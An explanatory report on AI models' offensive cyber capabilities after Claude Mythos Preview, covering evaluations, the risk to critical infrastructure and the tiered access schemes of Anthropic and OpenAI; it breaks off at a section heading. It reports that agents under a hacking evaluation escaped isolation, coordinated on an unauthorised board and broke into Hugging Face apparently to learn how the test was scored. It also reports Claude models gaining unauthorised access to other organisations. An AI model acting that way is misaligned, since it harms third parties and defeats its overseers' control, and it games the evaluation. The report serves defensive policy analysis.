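# Could an AI tool able to break into any system be kept restricted, and how much harm would it do to critical infrastructure?

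## The claim, the reply and the security background

AI-enabled hacking is the use of artificial intelligence to find weaknesses in computer systems and break in through them. It became a wide public concern in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and declined to release it to the public. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic had not trained it to do this. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers may well produce it unintentionally as their models get better at programming.

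Much of the worry concerns critical infrastructure, meaning the services whose failure endangers lives or the economy, such as power, water, hospitals and payments.

### The claim and the reply

The strong form of the claim is that a single AI tool will be able to break into any computer system, and that anyone will soon be able to use it. Friedman (2026), a New York Times columnist, put this most boldly in *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview*. He wrote that if the tool became widely available, every criminal, terrorist organisation and small country could hack any major infrastructure system, and he imagined schoolchildren taking down the power grid after class. Wiblin (2026) said in *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that Anthropic had built an AI able to break into almost any computer on Earth. Some critics thought this alarmist,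 and Wiblin replied in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was 50/50 on the question.

Anthropic's own warning, in its 7 April announcement *Project Glasswing* (2026), was more careful. The company wrote that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyber attacks were only months away, as Fadilpašić reported in *'Act now'* (2026). Before Mythos, Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) had compared AI flaw-finding with reverse engineering, which was slow manual work until off-the-shelf tools let many more people do it.

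Flaws in "every major operating system" do not necessarily give access to "any system". Anthropic's published examples include one flaw that lets an outsider crash a machine and another that lets someone who already has an ordinary account take full control of one, but neither gets an outsider into a particular hospital's systems.

The reply is that defenders will have the tool first and will fix what it finds. Anthropic made this reply in the same announcement as the warning. It gave the model to a group of large technology companies and maintainers of important software so that they could look for flaws in their own products. Craig Mundie, a former research director at Microsoft whom Friedman consulted, proposed controlling who gets the new models and using the time gained to repair the software that runs key infrastructure, because hackers will get the tools "one way or another". Zvi,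 in *Claude Mythos #2*, a long commentary from the same week, fully accepted the claim about the model's powers and therefore thought the limited release necessary.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, took the reply furthest in *The zero-days are numbered*. It argued that attackers have had the upper hand because they need only one flaw, while defenders must find them all. The most subtle flaws took months of scarce human effort to discover, which an attacker could justify for one valuable target. But if a machine can now find every flaw that an expert could, and a well-designed program has a finite number of flaws, Mozilla argued, defenders can keep fixing them until few remain. Its one reservation was that programs written largely by AI may become too complex for people to understand, and flaws could then multiply as fast as anyone finds them.

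The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed with Mozilla in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that the technology favours defenders, provided they can make fixes and get them to users quickly. In Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, he explained why this condition often isn't met. Many systems cannot take fixes, many others never receive them, and finding and exploiting a flaw seems to be easier than finding and repairing it. He expected more danger in the short term but an advantage for defenders in the long term. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic had said much the same, citing fuzzers, which are programs that bombard software with random input until it crashes. When fuzzers first appeared, people also feared they would help attackers, but defenders now rely on them.

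*Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, an essay in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, does not accept even the conditional version. It argues that Mythos promises to give nearly anyone a coercive power once confined to the strongest governments, and that defensive AI cannot close the gap in time. Anthropic and Mundie also expect the capability to spread, so the disagreement is mostly about timing and about computers that nobody maintains.

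### An ordinary break-in

Intruders do not usually need a tool as advanced as Mythos. In the summer of 2024, intruders entered the network of a US federal agency through a vulnerability in GeoServer, an open-source program for sharing and editing map data. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, and this one let an outsider run commands on the server remotely. Paganini (2025) reports in *How threat actors breached a U.S. federal civilian agency* that the flaw was rated 9.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, and that several researchers had put exploits for it online. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control.

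A zero-day is a flaw that the program's maker does not know about, so no fix can exist. It becomes an N-day once it is public or the maker has issued a fix, called a patch. The latest version of the program may already include the patch, but the flaw remains open on every machine that lacks it. The patch gap is the time between a patch becoming publicly visible and its installation on a given machine.

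The intruders broke into the agency during its patch gap. BeyondMachines dates the patch to 18 June and the public disclosure to 30 June, and the first break-in followed on 11 July. Four days later the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defence body, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. On 24 July the intruders used the same flaw on a second GeoServer machine. The agency was still within the catalogue's patching period on that date, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Federal Agency Compromised Via GeoServer Exploit, CISA Reveals*, so it could have met the official deadline and still lost the second server.

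The intruders had located the vulnerable servers with a commercial scanning program. Once inside, they relied little on software flaws. They downloaded freely available tools to keep their access, moved on to a web server, and got passwords mainly by brute force, which means trying many guesses. The agency's monitoring software eventually raised alerts, but CISA found that staff had not been reviewing such alerts continuously and had not tested their incident response plan.

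Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists the usual stages of an intrusion: initial access, foothold, credential access, privilege escalation (gaining higher-level rights), lateral movement (reaching further machines) and the objective, typically control of the domain. A domain is a group of computers under common administration. A server called the domain controller decides who may log in to what, so whoever controls that server controls nearly everything in the domain.

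CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes how the agency's red team, staff who attack an organisation with its permission, got from the outside to the domain controller of a US critical infrastructure operator. On a shared network drive, the team found a certificate, a file that serves as proof of identity, and used it to take over a machine that was allowed to act on behalf of other users. From there they obtained a login ticket for the domain controller. The operator's defenders noticed much of the activity on their Linux machines only after CISA told them about the vulnerability the team had used to get in. The defenders then took the affected website off the public internet but left the server running.

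The team also reached a dashboard for operational technology (OT), the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Access to OT can turn a breach of office computers into a disruption of electricity or water. Defenders try to prevent this by hardening their systems, which includes finding and fixing flaws, closing exposed connections and limiting what an intruder can reach. Hardening covers badly placed certificates as well as coding errors.

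AI models make several of these stages easier, most clearly the writing of exploits. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker can find a flaw from its patch by comparing the program before and after the repair, seeing which lines changed, and working backwards. This used to be slow, specialised work. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the patch that would have stopped it, and of 25 N-days in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 took a month or more to exploit. That delay gave administrators time to install fixes, but Xiao and colleagues argue that models have largely removed it. They add that an attacker must still find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, all of which takes time and resources.

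Whether an attacker can get such help depends in part on where the model runs. A hosted model, such as Mythos, runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can monitor use and withdraw access. An open-weight model has files that anyone can download, alter and run, and nobody can recall it afterwards. Its users can also remove the refusals its developer trained into it. Staged access means giving a capable hosted model first to vetted defenders, and only later or never to the public. The lead time is the period between when defenders first use a capability and when attackers can get it without safeguards.

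### Four conditions for the worst outcome

At its worst, the strong claim ends with small groups, or bored teenagers, cutting off power or water over wide areas and keeping it off. Four things must all hold for that to happen:

1. The tool works on nearly everything.
2. It spreads before the fixes do.
3. Infrastructure is exposed to it.
4. Access becomes lasting disruption.

A tool that can break into "nearly everything" has to work against closed commercial products and old industrial controllers as well as popular open-source programs, which are the easiest for a model to study because their code is public. It also has to get through the later stages of an intrusion, not just the first.

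The condition about spread is a race, and a rough inequality captures it. Let *L* be the lead time, *F* the time that defenders need to find a flaw and write the fix, and *G* the patch gap on a particular machine. The defenders win the race for that flaw on that machine if

*F* + *G* < *L*.

AI greatly shortens *F* but does much less for *G*, which depends on maintenance schedules, staff and the willingness to switch something off for an hour. A browser that updates itself has a small *G*. Xiao and colleagues point out that industrial control systems and medical devices often have fixed maintenance windows or firmware that only the vendor can change. For equipment that will never receive a fix, *G* has no upper limit. Publishing a fix also tells attackers about the flaw, so shortening *F* while *G* stays long leaves systems exposed to a publicly known flaw. Fast discovery can therefore make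 an operator that patches slowly less safe for a while, even if attackers never obtain the restricted model.

Exposure is what an attacker can reach. A faulty pump controller is hard to attack remotely if no path leads to it from the internet or the office network, however good the tool. But many operators do not know what paths exist, or lack the people to close them. Steve Blank's *Anthropic Mythos* makes this its main objection to the defenders-first reply, arguing that early access helps the largest companies while the county water utility, the regional hospital and the municipal emergency call system stay unpatched.

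Most accounts of hacking stop once the intruder is in, so the last condition is easy to overlook. CISA's red team reached an OT dashboard, but whether a hostile intruder could have kept the service down for a week from there depends on what the dashboard can command, whether staff can run the equipment by hand, and how fast they can restore the computers or replace damaged parts. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) defends, with some nervousness, his view that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. His argument rests partly on the need for several things to go wrong together.

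All four conditions must hold for the worst outcome to happen, so showing that one fails is enough to rule it out, but lesser harm is still possible. The intruders at the federal agency needed only one known flaw and a slow patch, not a universal tool, and a criminal who locks up a single hospital's records needs little more. The conditions also tend to occur together. Organisations that patch late often have exposed equipment and poor backups too, so a small utility that is vulnerable on one count is likely to be vulnerable on the others. Multiplying four separate probabilities would therefore understate the danger to it.

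### Three meanings of "restricted"

People who ask whether such a tool could be kept restricted may have any of three things in mind.

In one sense, keeping the tool restricted means that nobody gets to use it. A developer can do this with its own model by never releasing it, but it cannot make its competitors do the same. Anthropic did not try this with Mythos, which it gave to its launch partners and over 40 other organisations from the start. Total secrecy would also defeat the defenders-first reply, since defenders could not use the tool to fix flaws.

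More commonly, "restricted" means that legitimate users have the tool while criminals and hostile states do not. To achieve this, the developer must vet customers, monitor their use, block dangerous requests and prevent theft of the model's files. These measures require a hosted model, and they protect only that model. If another developer publishes the files of an equally capable one, anyone can get the same capability without going through the first developer's controls.

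The weakest meaning of "kept restricted" is delay, with attackers getting the capability months after defenders do. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, defended the restriction because it gave trusted teams extra time to get ahead of the risks, and Mundie's plan also assumes only a delay. Whether the tool can be kept restricted in this sense depends on how long the delay lasts. By July 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. Schneier thought the lead had already gone, at least in finding flaws. In May he cited a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, by then on general release, was comparable to Mythos. However, GPT-5.5 was still a hosted model, so OpenAI could watch its users and cut them off.

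## How close current AI systems come to breaking into anything

To break into an organisation through a new flaw, a model must find the flaw, write an exploit, often chain several exploits together, and then move from machine to machine. Models are far better at some of these steps than others, and most published tests cover only part of the process.

### Finding flaws

Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview little help. They put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection and used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check its guesses, and wrote a report with a demonstration of the flaw. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and another copy then discarded findings too minor to matter.

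This turned up flaws in software that people had tested for decades. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. Another flaw, in the video library FFmpeg, had been missed in 16 years of review. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice here". If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, one real slice gets that number, and the program treats empty space as part of the picture and writes outside its own memory. Ordinary frames have only a handful of slices, which may be why random testing never triggered the flaw. However, Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker would struggle to do much with the FFmpeg flaw.

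It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws than earlier models. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the defenders in its early-access programme, so these organisations were also searching much harder than before.

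The file-transfer program curl gives a better comparison, because several AI tools had already scanned its code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Those improvements still save people a lot of checking. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

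Epoch AI wrote this in June, but a result from November suggests that newer models do find more flaws. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber, a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model for security research, found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity. Mozilla's engineers had already used several generations of AI models, including Mythos Preview, to harden the browser. Heavier spending may explain some of the 81 flaws, but probably not all of them.

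Firefox, FFmpeg and curl publish their source code, but many commercial products do not. Mythos Preview can partly make up for missing source code by reconstructing a plausible version from the finished program and searching that for flaws. Carlini and colleagues say they found flaws in closed-source browsers, operating systems and phone firmware this way, but withheld the details because the makers had not yet fixed them. GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws in a test without source code, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* That could easily be enough for an attacker, although a defender would still have most of the flaws left to find.

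### Writing and chaining exploits

Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in writing exploits. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. The experiment targeted only this component, which a complete browser runs inside a sandbox, a restricted area that an attacker must escape separately.

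Anthropic also runs its models against about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause from one to five, with five meaning the attacker controls what the program does next. Given one try at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, Opus 4.6 caused one crash above level two, while Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully patched programs. That is a big improvement, but ten programs is about 1% of the projects tested.

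Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of them about exploits, into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a range of three to thirteen months. On newer and harder tests, Mythos Preview was well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used a version of Mythos Preview saved partway through training, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received. Others used tests on which both models were already near the top score. The claim that Mythos Preview is overhyped therefore has some merit for its ability to find flaws, but very little for its ability to exploit them.

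Chaining flaws matters because modern systems are built so that one flaw is not enough to take control. Linux, for example, loads its core code, the kernel, at a random place in memory, so an attacker who can write to memory needs a separate flaw that reveals where to write. Carlini and colleagues have nearly a dozen examples of Mythos Preview chaining two, three or four flaws to take full control of a Linux machine.

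In all of these cases the attacker already had an ordinary account on the machine. Mythos Preview also found Linux flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them because of the kernel's layered defences. It did succeed on FreeBSD, another operating system, where it found a 17-year-old flaw that gives anyone on the internet full control of a server running a common file-sharing service, and wrote the exploit without help. The usual protections did not cover that piece of code, and FreeBSD does not randomise its kernel's location in memory. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that merely make an attack tedious to lose much of their value, since a model can work through tedious steps quickly, but they still recommend hard barriers such as randomised memory locations.

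GPT-6 Cyber did the same kind of work on a much larger scale. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI's agents examined a development version of the Linux kernel from mid-October and flagged 2,308 suspected flaws. They reproduced 1,724 of these and wrote 1,169 working exploits. After merging duplicates, OpenAI counted 948 distinct cases. The run cost about $1.21 million, or roughly $1,300 per case. To use these exploits, as with Mythos Preview's, an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine as an ordinary user. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* puts the number of previously unknown flaws at 588.

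OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, against 32.1% for its predecessor. In this test, the model receives a description of a real flaw and must use the flaw to run its own code on the target. Epoch AI notes that ExploitGym switches off standard protections by default, and that its makers think only 60–70% of the 898 flaws can be exploited in this way. If OpenAI used the same flaws and settings, GPT-6 Cyber reached about three quarters of the highest possible score, but under easier conditions than a real attacker would face. It also completed 95% of the tasks in another test, which targets server software that many companies use.

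These figures all come from the developer, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* noted that little independent verification existed. The Firefox flaws are the easiest to believe because Mozilla rated them itself and has released fixes for many of them. No one outside the developer has confirmed the success rates.

### Running a whole intrusion

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models can combine these skills. It began with short, self-contained tasks, but the best models now pass nearly all of them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of task a model could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert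 at least eight hours.

AISI therefore relies increasingly on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. A later checkpoint finished in 6 of 10. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had been using this later version since April, so AISI's first result understated the capabilities of the model they had. OpenAI has since reported 7 of 10 for its GPT-5.6 Sol model, but with only ten attempts each, a difference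 of one or two successes could easily be chance.

AISI's other early range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial part, so the failure didn't show whether it could attack industrial equipment. The later checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

These ranges are easier than most real targets. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks by itself once it had access, but said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

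AISI then built a harder range, called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, did well on The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy, so success on a weak network was a poor guide to success on a stronger one.

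The cybersecurity test Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used the test. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. AISI also saw the models carry out original security research for the first time, and called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

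Zero Energy still had no human defenders, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with attacks. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence authority, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

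Another tester also found almost no progress in evading a security team. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports that Astra scored 52% on evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra averaged a perfect score on short network-attack tasks and on tasks in finding and exploiting flaws. In longer scenarios, where a model must carry an attack through from start to finish and recover from its mistakes, Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for Sol and, according to Epoch AI, 29% for Mythos Preview. Astra is thus much better than Sol at running an attack but hardly any better at hiding one. Most tests do not penalise a model for activity that defenders would notice, so they probably overstate the danger to an organisation that watches for attacks. They may be about right for one where nobody reads the alerts,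 like the federal agency breached in 2024.

OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Under the definition in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find flaws and write working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. In August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met this standard, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed in September that it did. The first criterion requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, so a model can meet it without being able to break into all of them.

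### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked it. Four days later, OpenAI discovered that the attackers were probably its own agents, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The agents had been taking a test of their hacking ability and should have been isolated from the outside world.

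METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in August. It found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

The Hugging Face attack answers a common doubt about cyber ranges, that a simulated network may be nothing like a real one, because the agents broke into a working company that had not agreed to any test. Astra was not among those agents, so models less capable than the current best were enough. However, a success rate can't be estimated from one break-in, and few criminals can run hundreds of agents at once on a leading laboratory's computers. The attack was also discovered within days, consistent with Irregular's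 finding that models are not especially good at staying hidden.

### What "any system" leaves out

Irregular also tested Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, without planting any flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system that an attacker with network access could use to run commands on the server. It also broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, although the testers had turned off the sandbox that would normally contain such an attack.

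Astra failed the other 140 challenges, including every one in the hardest category. Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's Critical rating unless Irregular set a higher bar for "fully hardened" than OpenAI did for "hardened". The finding also applies to only one model at one date, and limits like this have not lasted long in 2026.

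However good a model is, it cannot send commands to a machine that isn't connected to anything. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably reached machines like this on USB sticks. A model could write a program like Stuxnet, but someone would still have to carry it in or plug in an infected device.

Formally verified code comes with a mathematical proof that it does exactly what its specification says. If the proof is sound, the code has no coding errors for a model to find. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel of around 10,000 lines. Linux has tens of millions of lines, and nobody has come close to proving all of it correct. The guarantee also depends on the hardware working properly and the specification describing the right behavior.

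Memory-safe programming languages, which prevent many common errors automatically, are much more widespread but offer a weaker guarantee. Mythos Preview found a flaw in a program that was written in a memory-safe language and isolates a cloud service's customers from each other. Such programs must sometimes bypass the language's protections to work with the hardware, and the flaw was in code that did this. The model could not turn the flaw into a working exploit.

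Mechanical safeguards are out of reach of a network attack. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure overcomes the spring, and no message over a network can hold it shut. But many safeguards that used to be mechanical are now digital. Protective relays, which tell circuit breakers to open when something goes wrong on a power line, are often small computers. Rob T. Lee of the industrial security company Dragos told Help Net Security that a leading AI model, tested on a mock power plant with almost no instructions, found two zero-days (previously unknown vulnerabilities) in the engineering software that manages relay data. These exposed the protection settings and the logic that trips the breakers, but knowing how a breaker is set to trip does not mean an attacker can trip it. The test was also a laboratory exercise, which Lee described in a statement that accompanied OpenAI's product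 launch.

The phrase "any system" can also understate the danger, because an intruder with a valid password does not need a flaw. The computer is working as its makers intended when it lets the intruder in, so neither a patch nor a mathematical proof would help. The intruders used guessed passwords to get further into the federal agency, and CISA's red team did much the same with a misplaced certificate.

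A stolen password can also give an attacker the initial access that the AI models' most impressive exploits require. GPT-6 Cyber's 948 routes to full control of Linux all start from an ordinary user's account on the machine, and any employee's login to that machine will do. So besides fixing flaws within hours, Haigh advised organisations to take ordinary precautions, such as taking services off the internet if they don't need to be there, protecting administrators' accounts, and adopting passkeys, which let people log in without a password that could be guessed or stolen.

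## Limiting access to a hosted model

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026, it gave access only to a small group of vetted customers, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026). This kept almost everyone else from requesting exploits like those the model had written for Linux. A developer can keep criminals from using a hosted model in several ways, each of which blocks a different kind of misuse.

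### The layers of restriction

The most direct option is to withhold the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview because it wanted better safeguards before releasing any model of that class, which it intended to test first on a less dangerous model. Withholding a model keeps outsiders from using it but doesn't prevent accidents in the developer's own tests. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Anthropic then reviewed its own evaluations and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations, according to Aspen Digital, the technology programme of an American policy institute.

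A developer can check that an organisation exists and does the work it claims to do before giving it access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires a company whose own staff want to write exploits to name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The company must also supply evidence, such as a current security certificate or a bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders to report flaws) that has run for at least a year. These checks should stop a criminal who applies under an invented company's name, but they are much less useful for predicting what a real company's employees will do once they have access.

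Checks on individual users guard against false names and stolen accounts. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations in its two higher tiers must run background checks on staff. From 15 December 2026, every member must also use a login method whose credentials a fake login page cannot capture. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced that individual members would need a hardware security key, a small device used to log in, from 1 September.

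Refusals and classifiers restrict a hosted model by request rather than by user. Refusals come from the model's own training. A classifier is a separate program that scans requests and answers and blocks the ones that look dangerous. OpenAI measured how often its models complete advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with all its safeguards on, and 2.0% for approved defenders, for whom OpenAI removes the classifiers. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. So on these requests the classifiers added very little to the model's own refusals. They may have more effect on routine security work, which OpenAI admits they sometimes block by mistake.

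Monitoring can catch an attack that isn't apparent from any single request. The developer records what users ask and what the model does, looks for patterns, and withdraws access if necessary. Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it retain this data. But some customers are exempt from data retention and can still use the programme for internal work, which leaves Anthropic with less data to review.

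Network restrictions make a stolen login less useful. International Business Times reports that GPT-6 Cyber by default accepts requests from software only if they come from an approved network. A thief therefore could not simply use the login from home, but an intruder already inside the customer's network still could.

All of these measures depend on the model's files staying on the developer's servers. Anyone who stole the files could use the model as freely as an open-weight one. The defense against such theft is ordinary computer security, and Swiss IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle* lists hardened infrastructure among the layers of protection OpenAI planned. That security doesn't prevent distillation, in which a customer uses a model's answers to train a copy.

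### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first chose organisations whose software many others depend on. Its launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and the programme had about 50 members in April 2026.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organizations on 2 June. They came from over 15 countries and included operators in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access to the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

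In the same announcement, Anthropic said it thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. These two positions are hard to reconcile in practice. Glasswing, with about 200 members, reached roughly a thousandth of the defenders Anthropic thought would need such tools.

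Anthropic then moved from restricting whole models to restricting what each user could do with them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported on 9 June that a new model, Fable 5, had deliberately cautious safeguards that diverted even some legitimate security work away from it, and that Anthropic planned a formal programme to decide who could use the less restricted Mythos 5. In August the company made Mythos 5's cyber abilities available through security firms' products. It also created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

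On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into the highest. The table shows the rules as of early December.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
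| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and several other uses in every access tier. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each new application for Specialized Access. Running a power company is not enough to qualify for Specialized Access, because Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most infrastructure operators. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model on a client's systems.

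All three tiers include recent Mythos models. In April, only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview. Since October, independent researchers have been able to apply for its successors if they have a paid account, a passport and a plausible description of their security work. They get a more tightly controlled version than professional attack teams do, so much now depends on how well the classifiers distinguish one kind of work from another.

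### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI had planned a similar scheme before Mythos Preview existed, announcing in December 2025 that it would give security professionals tiered access. It then launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cyber capability, according to TechRadar's *Mythos enters the chat*.

Anthropic had withheld a whole model, but OpenAI usually released a general model and restricted the more permissive versions. It offered three levels of access to GPT-5.5. Ordinary users had the standard safeguards, verified defenders had safeguards that interfered less with their work, and a few specialists could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks and break-in tests. In June OpenAI argued that frontier defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few".

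In August the company reorganised this access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers. Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike could build the models into their own products and services. A small business can therefore benefit from the models without joining Daybreak, although the company providing the product or service decides what the business can do with them. In the managed services that OpenAI describes, the provider's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives only the results.

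OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers in November and said the rest would get it over the following weeks. The same day, it made the older GPT-5.6-Cyber available to all Red customers. Each generation thus starts with a small group and reaches more customers as OpenAI introduces the next.

OpenAI also added safeguards for GPT-6 Cyber, including checks that the model does only what the user is authorized to do, and limits on requests that could severely harm essential services. It reported that the model went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded test runs without special safety instructions, against 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. At that lower rate, 100,000 runs would still include about 70 failures. Thousands of security professionals use Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, so even rare failures could matter.

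### Where restriction leaks

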